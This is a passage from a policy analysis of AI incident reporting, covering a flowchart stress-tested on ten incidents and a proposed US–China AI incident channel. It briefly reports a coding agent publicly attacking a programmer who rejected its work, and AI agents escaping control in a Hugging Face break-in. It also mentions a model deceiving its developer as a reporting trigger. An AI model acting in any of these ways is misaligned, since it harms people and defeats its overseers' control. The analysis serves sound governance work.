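The flowchart was tested on ten incidents, with details varied to see when the result changed. Five were serious enough to escalate: the espionage campaign that used Claude, a flood of sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian propaganda operations. Two others led to alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtain 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work.

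The flowchart discarded three incidents. It excluded an alleged plot in India to use ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets fell under the military exclusion. The flowchart also excluded OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting, because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger rather than a cause of it.

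The study found four ways existing rules miss incidents. The first is that they wait for confirmed harm, which a developer often can't see. The developer knows about the hazard but has little incentive to report it voluntarily, which the study treats as an argument for mandatory reporting.

Rules also miss harm when they judge each incident separately. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour, and each one might look only moderately serious. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms require them to add up computer failures that share a root cause, but the AI rules have no equivalent. This could matter for emergencies too, since OpenAI's staff dealt with the warning signs of June and early July one at a time, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

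Some legal thresholds are hard to apply. For example, a developer can't easily tell from its own data whether a model has infringed a law that protects fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude smaller incidents that are still serious.

The last problem is harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule written for separate events would either never apply to such harm or always apply. The study recommends measuring it continuously and reporting any abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud. Such reports would be useful, although slow, steady harm isn't an emergency.

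The stress test is better at exposing gaps than at measuring how often they matter. The researchers chose the incidents, designed the flowchart and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. The results aren't entirely consistent. The fake images and the psychological harm were escalated for their severity, but neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. It also isn't obvious which of the three grounds for immediate escalation the espionage campaign met.

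### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold official talks on AI. On 20 September, in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the proposal covered AI incidents that count as national security threats. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

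President Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced an agreement on AI, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists seventh of eight. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same sentence from the White House, but with "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Stan reports that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's text doesn't use it.

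The announcement didn't define an incident. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which makes a binding duty to report unlikely. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It reported that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn about incidents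 involving "its models". If that is the intended scope, the channel might not cover an attack by a model nobody has identified yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions the incident channel or whether the November exchange took place. Of the three accounts, only BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", so it is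 weak evidence of a separate commitment.

The two governments had limited trust in each other. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Outsiders know that the channel is supposed to exist, but they can't tell whether anyone would answer a message sent through it until one of the governments publishes more.

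### Should the channel exclude incidents blamed on a state?

The most detailed public proposal for the channel's scope is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, after the Beijing summit. It provisionally recommends a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, limited to technical facts about shared risks. These include accidents, loss of control, misuse by people who don't work for a state, and thefts by third parties. The two governments would handle "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere and would not use the channel to argue about who was responsible.

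They have good historical reasons for keeping it narrow. Nobody in Beijing answered when American officials called the hotline after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. The two countries' defence ministries have their own telephone link, but a call requires 48 hours' notice. In that time, a self-replicating system that doubled every three hours could grow from one copy to about 65,000. China also did not use the defence link during disputes in 2022 and 2023. Elmgren and Koh therefore recommend regular exchanges in quiet times, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need a habit of talking.

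The exclusion fits the theory in one respect, because a warning to a government about its own spies is an accusation, and a channel full of accusations might not last long. But it would also remove three of the five incidents that escalated in the stress test, which were attributed to states. The other two, the fake images and the psychological harm, probably don't meet IAPS's definition of an incident, which requires a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. So the channel might have carried none of the five. It would still have been useful for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened after the stress test and was a loss of control.

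The main objection to a strict exclusion is that the sender often doesn't know who is responsible when a warning would be most useful. If American officials had suspected China of the Hugging Face break-in, the exclusion could have kept them silent until OpenAI identified its own models, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Officials would face the same problem if a developer had traced its stolen weights only to a rented server. Investigators usually can't settle attribution until late in their work, so it is a poor test for whether to send an initial warning.

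Elmgren and Koh's wording leaves some room for this, because an incident with no known culprit isn't "state-attributed". But officials would still have to decide how much suspicion rules out using the channel, and they might wait for more evidence first. Under this rule, if a break-in is public and Washington doesn't use the channel, Beijing may conclude that Washington blames China. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could also call it a foreign attack and say that it didn't belong in the channel.

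The health regulations avoid these problems by applying to an outbreak whatever its origin. Gomez and colleagues likewise left the culprit's intentions out of their eight criteria, because officials can rarely establish intent at the start and don't need it to decide whether other countries should know.

IAPS's ban on arguing about responsibility may achieve most of what the exclusion is meant to achieve. As in the earlier example with spies and criminals, a warning that describes only a flaw and its fix can be worth giving even if the receiver may be responsible. The exclusion could then be narrowed to incidents where one government has publicly blamed the other. Those incidents would need another route, and the obvious one is between the two militaries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the two armed forces intend to agree on crisis communication, but IAPS considers military channels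 especially likely to fail when relations are bad.

### Does any rule ask whether the receiver can check?

| Rule or proposal | Does it ask whom the hazard can reach? | What can the receiver check with? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | Yes, this is the trigger | Its own detectors, the sender's measurements and answers to its questions |
| International Health Regulations | Yes, in one of four questions | The government's reply to the WHO |
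| EU Act and Code of Practice | No | For EU officials, a description of the evidence and the power to demand more |
| SB 53 | No | For California, a short statement of what happened |
| The eight-criterion flowchart | Yes, in two criteria | Nothing specific |
| US–China channel, as announced | Not in either government's text | Nothing specific |
| IAPS proposal | Yes, by limiting the channel to shared risks | Technical information, in a format still to be agreed |

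None of these schemes includes the receiver's ability to check the warning in its trigger. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors for their flowchart. The closest was a gap in capacity or information, but they treated it as a reason to coordinate internationally and didn't consider whether anyone would believe the warning. Under SB 53, a developer must report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but need not provide evidence.

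Verifiability also affects whether a duty to report will work. Suppose that others discover a forbidden silence with probability r, and that discovery costs the sender F. Silence then costs the sender s + rF on average, so it will warn if

k ≤ s + rF

The sender with s = 1 and k = 3 stays silent when it has no duty to report, but under a duty with a penalty F of 6, it will warn if the chance of discovery, r, is at least a third. For a large nuclear accident, r is close to 1 because radiation reaches detectors in other countries. For stolen model weights that the thief keeps private, r might be 2%, and F would have to be at least 100 for the sender to warn. A voluntary channel adds no penalty, so it will carry only the warnings that a government already wants to send.

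Requiring proof before anyone may send a warning would be a mistake because it would block an early alert about a self-replicating system and almost any warning based on what a laboratory learns about an unreleased model. The sender could state how the receiver might check each claim, for example by examining a particular infected machine or trying a deposited secret phrase. If the receiver can't check a claim, the sender could say so and ask only for inexpensive precautions.

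Sorting incidents by whether a foreign state can verify the warning and shares the hazard would also change which warnings get priority. Flaws in open-source software that both countries use can be good subjects for a warning between rivals, because they are easy to test and can harm both sides. No AI rule in the comparison covers these flaws until somebody exploits them. The one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require harm is a model's deception of its developer, which foreigners can hardly check. That trigger is still sensible for California, whose officials can question the company, but a rival government would need more than a copy of the report to verify the claim.

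Evidence can follow the first message. The EU's Code already asks for a quick initial report, regular updates and a final report after the developer has resolved the incident. A US–China channel could work the same way, with the sender marking in the first message which claims the receiver can't yet check. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose that the two countries also agree on definitions and review incidents together. A review would come too late to prevent an unnecessary shutdown, but a government that expected its warning to be reviewed would have more to lose by raising a false alarm.
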